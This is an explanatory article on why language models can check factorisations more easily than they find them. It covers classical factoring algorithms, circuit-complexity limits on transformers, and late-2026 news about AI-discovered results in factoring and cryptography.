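# Language models and integer factorisation: finding factors, checking them by multiplication, and what the difference shows about model reasoning

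## What does it mean to factor a number, and to check the answer?

Integer factorisation means writing a whole number as a product of smaller whole numbers. For example, 15 is 3 × 5, and 60 is 6 × 10. The 6 and 10 can be factored again, which gives 60 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 5. These factors can't be broken down further because 2, 3 and 5 are primes. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Every whole number above 1 is either a prime or a product of primes, and that product is unique apart from the order of its factors. Starting from 60 = 4 × 15 also gives two 2s, one 3 and one 5.

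Factoring small numbers is schoolwork, and Fibonacci described the schoolbook method in 1202. Factoring numbers of several hundred digits is hard for every published method that runs on an ordinary computer. This claim covers only published methods because Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported undisclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet. Checking the factors by multiplying them is easy at all these sizes. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can show a similar-looking gap between finding factors and checking them. A model may produce a wrong factorisation and then reject it when someone asks about it separately. Whether this gap has anything to do with the mathematical difficulty of factoring is less obvious than it looks.

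Most experiments use semiprimes, which are products of exactly two primes. *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026) describes the semiprimes used in RSA encryption as products of two different, large, randomly chosen primes with the same number of binary digits, or bits. A semiprime is balanced if its primes are of similar length. Researchers usually give a semiprime's size as its own length in bits. A second measure is its factor bits, the length of each prime in bits, which is about half as much. The running example here is 8,633, which is 89 × 97. In binary, 89 is 1011001 and 97 is 1100001, so 8,633 has 7 factor bits. It is itself 14 bits long. Balance matters because an unbalanced semiprime can be trivial to factor. For example, 8,674 is slightly larger than 8,633, but it is even, so halving it gives its other prime factor,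 4,337.

### Finding 89 × 97, and checking it

The schoolbook method is trial division, which means dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) until one goes in exactly. Take 8,633. It is odd, so 2 fails. Its digits add up to 20, which is not a multiple of 3, so 3 fails. It does not end in 0 or 5, so 5 fails. Dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, 11 leaves 9, and 13 leaves 1. The primes from 17 to 83 all leave remainders too. A remainder of 1 is no nearer to success than a remainder of 50, so it doesn't help that 13 × 664 and 83 × 104 both come to 8,632. Then 89 goes in exactly 97 times. It is the twenty-fourth prime, so the search took 24 divisions, 23 of which failed.

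If both factors of a number were larger than its square root, their product would be larger than the number, so at least one factor must be at or below the root. The square root of 8,633 is a little under 93, and 89 is the last prime below it, so the search could hardly have taken longer. If 89 had not divided 8,633 either, the search would have ended there and shown that 8,633 was prime. No further divisions are needed to show that the other factor, 97, is prime, because any smaller prime that divided 97 would also divide 8,633 and would have been found earlier.

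One checks the answer by multiplying the factors. Ninety-seven is three less than a hundred, so 89 × 97 is 8,900 − 267, which is 8,633. That takes a few seconds on paper, and the person doing it need not know how anyone found the factors or how to factor another number.

"Checking" a factorisation can mean several things, and experiments on language models do not all use the same check. One check is whether a single proposed factor, such as 89, divides 8,633. Another is whether a whole proposed equation, such as 89 × 97 = 8,633, is correct. A third is whether the factors 89 and 97 are prime, which does not involve 8,633. A claim can pass one of these checks and fail another.

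| Claim | Does the first factor divide the number? | Does the product match? | Are both factors prime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,633 = 89 × 97 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8,633 = 89 × 107 | Yes | No, it is 9,523 | Yes |
| 8,633 = 17 × 509 | No, remainder 14 | No, it is 8,653 | Yes |
| 9,685 = 13 × 745 | Yes | Yes | No, 745 = 5 × 149 |

A complete check of a prime factorisation confirms that the factors multiply to the original number and that each factor is prime. A program that does both is an exact checker, meaning that it accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. Testing whether a factor is prime is easy for small numbers (for 97, one need only try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7), and for long numbers there are fast tests that do not involve finding any factors. O'Donoghue and colleagues note that a computer can verify any proposed factorisation in polynomial time, which means that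 the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number's length. If the number is known to be a semiprime, the primality test is almost unnecessary. There is only one way to write a semiprime as a product of two factors above 1, so it is enough to check that both proposed factors are above 1 and that their product matches.

### Generation and verification

In research on language models, generation means producing an answer, and verification means judging a proposed one. Given only 8,633, a model generates an answer by giving the factors 89 and 97. It verifies an answer by deciding whether a proposal such as 89 × 97 is right. A good verifier must accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones. The generation-verification gap is the difference between a model's success at generation and its success at verification.

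*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) points out that people have used the term for at least three things. In a factual gap, a model may fail on "What is the capital of France?" but get "Is Paris the capital of France?" right. This resembles the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list, and the gap depends on how often the fact appeared in the training text. In an aesthetic gap, a model prefers better writing than it can produce, and no one can measure the quality objectively. Factoring belongs with the computational gap, where the answer follows from the question by calculation and seems to take more work to find than to check. A model is unlikely to have seen 8,633 = 89 × 97 often enough to remember it as it remembers the capital of France, although some memorisation is possible for numbers this small. A model that did remember the equation would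 be recalling the factors rather than calculating them.

Their method of scoring the factual gap carries over well to factoring. The verification score is a model's accuracy at accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones, minus the accuracy it would get by always giving the more common verdict. If half of the proposals are wrong, only accuracy above 50 per cent counts; if one in ten is wrong, only accuracy above 90 per cent does. They also warn that the choice of wrong proposals matters, because it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". The same is true in arithmetic. The proposal 8,633 = 88 × 98 is easy to reject because a product of even numbers is even. The product 17 × 509 ends in the right digit and misses 8,633 by only 20, so rejecting it takes something much closer to real multiplication.

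### What a language model does with the question

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language-related tasks. Most current ones are transformers, a type of neural network that passes information through a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the layer below. Nobody writes a division routine into the network, so any arithmetic it can do comes from training, which adjusts the strengths of the connections between its nodes.

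The model handles text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. When someone types a question, the model turns the tokens into lists of numbers and runs them through all its layers once, which is called a forward pass. The pass produces a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The model then makes another pass over the longer text to get the next token. Every pass goes through the same number of layers, however hard the question is, so the model uses as many layers to begin answering "What is 2 + 2?" as it does to begin answering "What are the prime factors of 8,633?"

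If a model answers a factoring question straight away, its first token has to contain the beginning of a factor or, if the question is yes-or-no, the whole verdict. It has had no chance to write out 24 divisions first. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) based their account of model errors on this point in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. The models they tested nearly always gave the verdict on a yes-or-no question first and explained it afterwards, so the explanation had to fit an answer already given.

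A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. It adds computation because the model runs another forward pass for each token. It also lets the model reuse earlier results. Once the model has written that 7 goes into 8,633 with remainder 2, it can read that result in later passes instead of working it out again. Models trained to write long chains of this kind before answering are called reasoning models. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then justified this line by line. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. It wrote out a small search with a check on each candidate,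 as in trial division. The extra length does not guarantee better reasoning, though, and Bengio and colleagues cite work showing that chains of thought can be irrelevant, unproductive or repetitive.

All of this counts as unaided work, because the model produces the whole chain of thought itself, however long it runs. Developers can also give a model tools, by connecting it to a calculator or by letting it write a program for a computer to run. A program of a few lines can factor 8,633 in a tiny fraction of a second by trying every divisor in turn, and the computer won't skip a divisor or get a remainder wrong. The model has to know which program to write, but the computer does the divisions. A high score with code is therefore little evidence that the model can factor a number itself.

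### The puzzle

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether 9,677 is prime. It is, but GPT-4 answered that it is not and gave the factorisation 13 × 745. That product is 9,685, and the last digit alone rules the claim out, since 3 × 5 ends in 5. The researchers then asked in a new session, where the model had no access to its earlier reply, whether 13 divides 9,677, and GPT-4 correctly answered no. The same thing happened with the prime 10,733, for which GPT-4 proposed 3 × 3,577 and then, in a separate session, rejected 3 as a divisor.

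These questions are about divisibility, in the sense of the table's second column. The researchers did not ask the model to multiply 13 by 745. The right answer to each question was no, so a model inclined to answer no would have appeared competent without calculating anything. Even so, the example illustrates the puzzle. A model that fails to find a number's factors, but correctly accepts and rejects factors that other people propose, has some ability that it did not or could not use to find them.

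The case is strongest for divisibility, because trial division consists almost entirely of divisibility tests. If a model can reliably tell whether each prime up to 89 divides 8,633, it can already do every hard step of trial division. It only has to go through the primes in order, keep its place, and stop at the first one that divides 8,633. A model that can only judge finished equations, such as 89 × 97 = 8,633, has less to work with, because it would have to come up with both factors before it could check them.

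A model that can test divisibility but gives wrong factors may have failed to use that ability, or may have had no practical way to use it. For 8,633, there are at most 24 primes to test. If a model can test them all correctly but still gives wrong factors, it probably didn't run the tests, perhaps because its first token committed it to an answer. For a balanced twenty-digit semiprime, there can be about 455 million primes to try, too many for any chain of thought. A model could then test divisibility perfectly and still be unable to factor the number, so the gap would not be evidence of an unused ability. A third possibility is that the model never used division to judge proposed factors, and instead relied on a shortcut, such as checking the last digit, which rules out bad proposals but doesn't help find good ones.

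Factoring is a good case for telling these apart because every number has exactly one correct answer and a program can check any proposal without error. The experimenter can also control the difficulty by choosing the length of the primes.

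## Why is factoring harder than multiplying?

Multiplication follows a fixed procedure, so the amount of work is known in advance. The schoolbook method multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, so two d-digit numbers take about d² digit products, plus some adding and carrying. For example, 89 × 97 takes four products: 8 × 9, 8 × 7, 9 × 9 and 9 × 7. Factoring by trial division can take anywhere from a single division to one for every prime up to the number's square root. A balanced semiprime takes close to the maximum, because its smaller factor is never far below the square root.

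| Digits in the number | Digits in each factor, if balanced | Digit products to check the answer | Primes that trial division may need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 168 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 1,229 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 9,592 |
| 12 | 6 | 36 | 78,498 |

The table understates the difference, because dividing by a six-digit prime takes many digit operations. The count of primes also grows exponentially with the length of the number. Two more digits multiply it by seven or eight in this range, and by nearly ten when the number is long. The count of digit products grows only as the square of the length, which is polynomial growth. For a 2,048-bit number (617 decimal digits), a common size for RSA keys, checking the factors takes about 95,000 digit products, which a computer does in an instant, while there are about 10^305 primes below the number's square root.

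Very long numbers can be multiplied faster than by the schoolbook method. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) explains the standard faster method using 1,234 × 5,678. Adding the digit products in each column without carrying gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying turns these totals into 7,006,652. The fast Fourier transform converts each number's digits into another list of values. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and converting back gives the column totals without pairing every digit with every other. For n-digit numbers, this takes only slightly more than n log n work, instead of n². OpenAI's AI-discovered method from 2026 goes below n log n, but vitalik.eth calls it "galactic" because its overheads are too large for it to help at any practical size.

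### How much the method matters

Trial division needs 24 divisions to factor 8,633, but a method that Pierre de Fermat devised in the seventeenth century factors it at the first attempt. It uses the identity x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y), which turns any difference of two squares into a product. The method starts with the first whole number above the square root of n, squares it, subtracts n, and checks whether the result is a square. If it isn't, the method repeats these steps with the next whole number. For 8,633 the first number to try is 93, and 93² − 8,633 = 16 = 4², so the factors are 93 − 4 = 89 and 93 + 4 = 97.

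This works quickly because x is always the average of the two factors, and here the average is right next to the square root. For 8,637, which is only four larger, the factors are 3 and 2,879. Their average is 1,441, so Fermat's method has to try every x from 93 to 1,441, a total of 1,349 values. Trial division finds the 3 with the second prime it tries. How hard a number is to factor therefore depends on the method as well as the number's size.

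Knowing the rough ratio between the factors can make Fermat's method faster. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe Lawrence's 1895 extension, which first multiplies n by a small number chosen to bring the factors closer together. For example, 8,639 = 53 × 163, where one factor is about three times the other. Fermat's method alone needs 16 tries to find them. Multiplying 8,639 by 3 gives 25,917, and 161² − 25,917 = 4 = 2², so the first try gives 25,917 = 159 × 163. Dividing 159 by the extra 3 gives 53.

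Pollard's rho, which John Pollard published in 1975, finds a factor by using a repeated remainder. To factor 8,633, the method can start with 2, then repeatedly square, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 8,633. This gives 2, 5, 26, 677, 781 and so on. After division by 97, these numbers leave remainders 2, 5, 26, 95 and 5. Because 5 and 781 leave the same remainder, their difference, 781 − 5 = 776, must be a multiple of 97. Someone who doesn't know the factors can't see that repeat, but can compute the greatest common divisor of 776 and 8,633, which is 97, in a few divisions with Euclid's algorithm.

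The number 8,633 is a lucky case. The first repeat usually comes after roughly √p steps, where p is the smaller factor, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group are likely to share a birthday. A balanced twenty-digit semiprime takes around 100,000 steps, compared with up to 455 million trial divisions. The work still grows exponentially with the number of digits, increasing about tenfold for every four extra digits.

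### The sieves

The quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance introduced in the 1980s, extends Fermat's method by looking for remainders whose product is a square, rather than a single remainder that is a square. Fermat's method would need 17 tries to factor 1,649. The first three remainders are 41² − 1,649 = 32, 42² − 1,649 = 115 and 43² − 1,649 = 200. None of them is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80². Multiplying 41 by 43 gives 1,763, which leaves 114 after division by 1,649, so 114² and 80² differ by a multiple of 1,649 (6,596 = 4 × 1,649). The greatest common divisor of 114 − 80 = 34 and 1,649 is 17, which is one factor, and the other is 97.

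The remainders 32 and 200 were useful because they factor into very small primes, with 32 = 2⁵ and 200 = 2³ × 5². Mathematicians call such numbers smooth. The sieve quickly picks out smooth remainders from a long list. Once the computer has enough of them, it solves a system of equations to find a set whose product contains every prime an even number of times, which makes the product a square. If a set gives only the trivial factors 1 and n, the computer tries another.

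The general number field sieve follows the same plan, but replaces x² − n with polynomials of higher degree and works in number systems that contain their roots. The numbers it has to break up are smaller, and smaller numbers are more often smooth. It is the fastest published classical method for large balanced semiprimes, and the largest RSA number that anyone has publicly acknowledged factoring has 896 bits. O'Donoghue and colleagues give its running time as

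$$e^{(c + o(1))\, m^{1/3} (\ln m)^{2/3}}, \quad \text{where } m = \ln n \text{ and } c = \sqrt[3]{64/9} \approx 1.923.$$

Here m is the natural logarithm of n, which is proportional to the number of digits in n, and o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows. The exponent 1/3 on m matters most, and theorists call this speed class L[1/3] after it. If that exponent were 1 and the exponent on ln m were 0, the formula would reduce to about n^c, which is exponential in the number of digits. If they were 0 and 1, it would reduce to about m^c, which is polynomial. The sieve's running time is sub-exponential but grows faster than any polynomial. Without the o(1) term, the formula gives about 10^26 steps for a 1,024-bit number and 10^35 for a 2,048-bit one. This doubling in length multiplies the sieve's work by about a billion and the work of schoolbook multiplication by four.

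### What is proved and what is believed

No one has published a proof that factoring is hard. People believe it is hard largely because decades of searching have produced no published fast method for ordinary computers. O'Donoghue and colleagues say it is widely believed that factoring lies outside P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Complexity classes such as P contain yes-or-no questions, so theorists use a decision version of factoring, which is whether n has a factor between 2 and k. A fast way to answer such questions would also be a fast way to factor. For 8,633, seven questions are enough to find 89, because each answer halves the range in which the smaller factor can lie.

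The decision version belongs to the class NP, because every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. If the question is whether 8,633 has a factor between 2 and 90, the proof is 89. It also belongs to coNP, because every "no" has such a proof too. If the question is whether 8,633 has a factor between 2 and 80, the proof is the prime factorisation 89 × 97, since both primes exceed 80.

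Factoring is in both NP and coNP, which is the main reason for thinking that it is not NP-complete. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. If an NP-complete problem were also in coNP, the two classes would be identical, and few theorists think they are.

For this reason, a proof that P differs from NP would not show that factoring is hard. It would place the NP-complete problems outside P, but factoring could still be in P. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post about a run of AI-generated proofs in complexity theory, that he now feels such a proof is not far off. If P equalled NP instead, factoring would be in P.

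Testing whether a number is prime, by contrast, is in P. *Classical Hardness of Learning Functions of Hamiltonians* (Hashimoto and Kawachi, 2026) cites the AKS test, which runs in polynomial time. An older, simpler test shows how a computer can test for primality without looking for factors. If n is an odd prime, 2 raised to the power n − 1 leaves remainder 1 after division by n. For 8,633 the remainder is 7,020, so 8,633 is not prime. The calculation needs only 13 squarings and a few doublings, and it does not reveal the factors, 89 and 97. Some composite numbers, such as 341 = 11 × 31, also pass this test, but AKS makes no errors. The primality questions that Zhang and colleagues put to GPT-4 are therefore instances of an easier problem than factoring.

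Peter Shor's algorithm can factor a number n in polynomial time on a quantum computer. It finds how often the remainders repeat when successive powers of a starting number are divided by n. For n = 8,633, the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 528 steps. Halfway through the cycle, 2²⁶⁴ leaves remainder 6,498. The numbers on either side are 6,497 = 89 × 73 and 6,499 = 97 × 67, and their greatest common divisors with 8,633 are its factors, 89 and 97. Some starting numbers fail, in which case one tries another. An ordinary computer can follow a cycle of 528 steps, but for an RSA number the cycle is usually far too long. O'Donoghue and colleagues put the work a quantum computer would need to find the cycle's length at about the cube of the RSA number's length.

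That requires a large quantum computer that can correct its own errors, and no one has built one. Recht (2026) argues in *Cryptopocalypse*, a post sceptical of the whole field, that no one has used a quantum computer to factor a number larger than 15.

These complexity classes all describe how the work grows as numbers get longer, so they can't explain why a language model would fail to factor a number as short as 8,633.

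### Making a hard problem with a known answer

Most numbers are easy to start factoring, because about 77 per cent of whole numbers are divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Multiplying two large primes produces a hard one. Near 2^1024 about one odd number in 355 is prime, so a computer can test random odd numbers until it finds a prime. Multiplying two such primes gives a 2,048-bit number. Whoever generated the primes already knows the factors, but anyone else who receives only the product has to factor it.

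Hashimoto and Kawachi distinguish generating RSA numbers from factoring them. A program that generates RSA numbers produces triples (N, p, q), whereas a solver is given only N. Being able to produce the triples quickly does not help the solver recover p and q. They assume that no polynomial-time method, even one that makes random choices, factors a random RSA number with more than a negligible chance of success. This is stronger than assuming that some numbers are hard to factor, because it concerns typical products of large random primes. Encryption needs the stronger assumption because keys are of little use if most of them are easy to break.

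Researchers who test AI models on factoring can start with the primes and multiply them, so that they already know the answer. O'Donoghue and colleagues drew two random whole numbers below 2^k, moved each up to the next prime, and multiplied the two primes. They could make as many questions as they liked this way, but how the primes are chosen still affects the difficulty. They did not require the first of the k binary digits to be 1, so about half of their primes are shorter than k bits, and a nominally 68-bit test includes some smaller numbers.

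### New proofs about running time

The derivation of the sieve's running-time formula relies on the assumption that the numbers arising in the sieve are smooth about as often as random numbers of the same size. This assumption works in practice, but no one had proved it, so researchers who wanted a guaranteed running time had to use much slower methods.

The guarantees were weakest for deterministic methods, which make no random choices. *On Factoring and Power Divisor Problems via Rank-3 Lattices* (2025) gives David Harvey's bound of about $N^{1/5}$ steps multiplied by a power of log N. For a 2,048-bit number, $N^{1/5}$ is about 10^123. *Improved deterministic integer factorization by quadratic-image sieving* (2026) gives a bound of $N^{1/5}$ times a multiplier that shrinks slowly as N grows. This multiplier is about a third at 2,048 bits if we ignore the terms that vanish for large N.

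A much larger improvement had already appeared in October, when Rousseau (2026) proved in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* that a deterministic method can factor N in $N^{o(1)}$ steps, meaning that the exponent falls below every fixed positive fraction as N grows. For every positive whole number k, there is a constant C_k such that the method takes at most C_k × 2^(n/k) steps on an n-bit number. The method counts how many divisors of N begin with given binary digits, which is enough to build up a factor digit by digit. The counting technique comes from that month's refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems need exponential time. The proof is about 35,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a reader has to check only the 13 lines that state the theorem. The theorem gives no values for the constants C_k,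 so it can't be used to predict the running time for any actual number, and it does not put factoring in P.

On 25 November 2026 Google Research posted six papers by Cogentic, a system of AI agents running on its Gemini 4 model. Two of them concern factoring. According to 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, the first gives a randomised method in the same speed class as the number field sieve, L[1/3], without unproved assumptions. The previous best guarantee, from 1992, was in the slower class L[1/2] (Faisal, 2026, *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*). Cook (2026), in *Las Vegas, Monte Carlo, and Integer Factorization*, presents the new method as a Las Vegas algorithm, whereas Faisal calls it deterministic. A Las Vegas algorithm makes random choices that affect how long it runs, but it never gives a wrong answer. The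 second paper removes the randomness and, by 杨's account, gives the first sub-exponential guarantee for a deterministic method, although Rousseau's bound, published a month earlier, was already sub-exponential in the broadest sense.

The running time proved in the first paper matches the number field sieve's only in speed class, although some reports have described the paper as proving the running time of the sieve itself. In the formula above, the practical sieve has a constant c of about 1.92, whereas 杨 gives the new method's constant as 105 (possibly a misprint for 10⁵). With c = 105, the formula yields about 10^1,921 steps for a 2,048-bit number, far more than trial division would need. The paper closes a 34-year-old gap in theory but does not make any factorisation faster.

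### The rumours and statements of late 2026

In the same week a rumour spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor on ordinary computers. Aaronson was its best-known source. On 25 November he wrote that he was virtually certain, from several reliable sources, that AI labs were holding back one or more "bombshells" in cryptography, but much less confident about what they were. The body of the post mentions no factoring method, but BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) credited him with the claim that OpenAI or Anthropic may have found one that runs in polynomial time. The same article quotes Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, who thought the rumour probably came from Google's papers and said that they "didn't break anything".

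As of 28 November, America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a draft tracker of such claims, listed no published factoring algorithm from any lab and no demonstration on a real RSA key. The first finding is too strong, because Google's two papers do contain factoring algorithms, though neither threatens a key.

Part of the rumour turned out to be about an Anthropic quantum algorithm for structured lattice problems, which Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, identified as the result he had known about. Some newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on those problems. The algorithm needs a quantum computer, and its overheads make it impractical even with one. Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, reported that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had obtained a copy, said the result did not concern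 RSA. Aaronson added that he had no specific information about any imminent danger to current encryption, only rumours that he could neither trace nor entirely dismiss.

Two days later, on 2 December, US security agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed further discoveries, which affected some cryptographic systems now in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another widely used kind of encryption.

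In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics. The companies said the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027. They are not publishing their methods, and the statement does not name RSA, factoring or any other system or problem.

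These clues fit a faster factoring method and an attack on elliptic curves equally well, because the post-quantum standards are meant to replace both RSA and elliptic curves. Breaking elliptic curves does not require factoring. Prince's advice covers both possibilities and may simply be cautious. On 7 December vitalik.eth described a rumoured attack on elliptic curves as the most feared of the results said to be coming. As of early December 2026, the public record contains new proofs about how fast factoring can be in theory, but no polynomial-time method for ordinary computers and no method that beats the existing ones in practice. Whether Anthropic or OpenAI has such a method is not public.

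*Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, lists faster factoring as an unsolved problem and explains how to submit a solution. An entrant submits a program and may choose the lengths of the two primes that are multiplied to make each test number. The verifier gives the program new semiprimes for up to 30 minutes and compares its time with an estimate for the best classical method on numbers of that shape. The methods to beat are the quadratic sieve, the number field sieve, and the elliptic-curve method, which works best when one factor is much smaller than the other. The program only has to beat one of these methods on the kind of numbers where that method is strongest.

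The program must be about 160,000 times faster than the classical method is estimated to be on a single core. Epoch AI got this figure by multiplying 16 for the use of several processor cores, 10 for errors in the estimate, and 1,000 for a real improvement in the algorithm. A program that uses the full 30 minutes on one number must therefore do what would take the classical method about nine years on one core. The threshold stops programs from passing through fast hardware or clever programming alone, but a thousandfold improvement in the algorithm would also score zero if the program ran on one core. Theoretical bounds such as Rousseau's cannot score without a program that runs quickly on actual integers.

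## What can a transformer compute in one pass, and what does writing out steps add?

Complexity classes such as P and NP describe a computer that can keep working until it finishes, but a language model that answers immediately has only a fixed number of layers for each token. Theorists have worked out quite precisely what those layers can compute by comparing the transformer with a much simpler machine, the Boolean circuit.

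### Circuits of fixed depth

A Boolean circuit passes bits through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. A threshold gate counts the 1s among its inputs and compares the count with a fixed number. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) gives the example of a gate that outputs 1 if at most three of its inputs are 1. On the input 110011, which has four 1s, it outputs 0. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps have to happen in sequence.

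TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. Each input length has its own circuit. The number of gates may grow polynomially with input length, but the depth stays below a fixed limit. A calculation with a long answer, such as a product, counts as one problem for each bit of the answer.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one forward pass of a limited-precision transformer can compute only functions in TC0. Limited precision means that the number of bits in each internal value grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. This is a mild restriction, since 20 bits are enough to number the positions in a million-token text. The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit. Attention, the operation by which each token collects information from the others, is the hardest part to replace because it averages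 values over the whole input. Threshold gates can add that many numbers in a constant number of layers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so stacking the small circuits gives one large circuit whose depth is also fixed.

The title refers to a limitation that comes with the architecture's speed. A transformer processes all its input tokens at once, which makes training on huge amounts of text practical but leaves few steps that can build on one another. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel design would have similar limits.

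### Multiplication, division and factoring

Multiplication is in TC0. In binary, 97 is 64 + 32 + 1, so 89 × 97 is the sum of three shifted copies of 89, namely 5,696, 2,848 and 89. One layer of AND gates produces all the copies. Adding them is harder, because on paper you add one column at a time, carrying from right to left. Threshold gates can instead count the 1s in every column at once. A few more layers combine the counts and work out all the carries, and the number of layers does not grow with the length of the numbers.

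In long division, each digit of the quotient depends on the remainder left by the previous digit. The circuit can avoid this chain by multiplying by 1/d instead of dividing by d. It gets 1/d from a series such as 1/(1 − v) = 1 + v + v² + …, whose terms it can compute independently. The main theorem of Hesse, Allender and Barrington's 2002 paper is that division is in TC0. Their 2014 *Corrigendum to “Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication”* withdrew part of a corollary in that paper, but the theorem stands.

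Two of the three checks on a factorisation are therefore in TC0: whether 89 divides 8,633, and whether 89 × 97 equals 8,633. No one has published a TC0 circuit for the third, which is whether the factors are prime. The primality test based on powers of 2 repeatedly squares a remainder, and each squaring uses the previous result. The third check is unnecessary if the number is known to be a semiprime.

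Placing a problem in TC0 does not show that a transformer can solve it in one pass, because Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem sets only an upper limit. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build a fixed-depth transformer that multiplies n-digit numbers without written steps, using internal vectors whose length grows as n². The paper also proves that if each internal value has a small fixed number of bits, as in the compressed formats some developers use to cut the cost of running models, the size of a fixed-depth transformer that does this must grow faster than any polynomial in n. At polynomial size, such a low-precision transformer can compute only what circuits without threshold gates can (a class called AC0), and mathematicians proved in the 1980s that these circuits cannot even decide whether most of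 their input bits are 1.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, later showed that a slightly idealised transformer can compute everything in TC0, including products and quotients, when polynomially many blank tokens are added after the input. This matches the upper limit. The blanks carry no information but give the transformer more positions to work in. For multiplying two n-digit numbers, n² blanks would provide one position for every pair of digits. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that such results still hold when the type of attention or the width of the model changes, whereas small design choices make a large difference to what transformers can compute without padding.

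Factoring, by contrast, has no published TC0 circuit. A constant-depth circuit could test every prime up to the input's square root in parallel, but it would need a separate block of gates for each prime, and the number of primes grows exponentially with the input's length.

Factoring is conjectured, but not proved, to lie outside TC0. This would follow from the common belief that factoring lies outside P, because everything in TC0 is also in P. A proof would also show that TC0 is smaller than NP, because the yes-or-no form of factoring is in NP. Merrill and Sabharwal had to assume this separation when they listed problems that transformers cannot solve. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026) describes the question of whether TC0 equals P as still open. The apparent hardness of factoring is itself an obstacle to proofs of this kind. If factoring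 is hard enough, TC0 circuits can compute functions that no efficient test can tell from random ones, and this defeats the usual strategy for proving that a class of circuits is weak.

TC0 separates problems by how much of the work can happen in parallel, and computing the product of two numbers is a generation task that falls inside it. These theorems therefore don't support the general rule, which some researchers draw from them, that checking is easy for transformers and finding is hard. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, cite Merrill and Sabharwal for the claim that "shallow or low-precision transformers" can often do verification, while generation is computationally harder. But checking can also be too hard for low-precision transformers. Samuel Buss proved in 1992 that checking a proposed product requires the same kind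 of counting as computing one, so a fixed-depth transformer with a few bits per value can't do either in one pass once the numbers are long enough.

### What written steps add

A very short chain of thought does not help much. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a result showing that a transformer stays inside TC0 if the number of tokens it writes grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that with longer chains, of polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

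The proof makes the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol written and the direction moved, so a computation of a thousand steps takes about a thousand tokens. The transformer has no tape, so it has to reconstruct which symbol the machine would read next. It adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's current position, uses attention to find the last step at which the machine was there, and looks up the symbol written at that step. If the transformer writes only polynomially many tokens, an ordinary computer can simulate the whole process in polynomial time, so the transformer cannot solve problems outside P.

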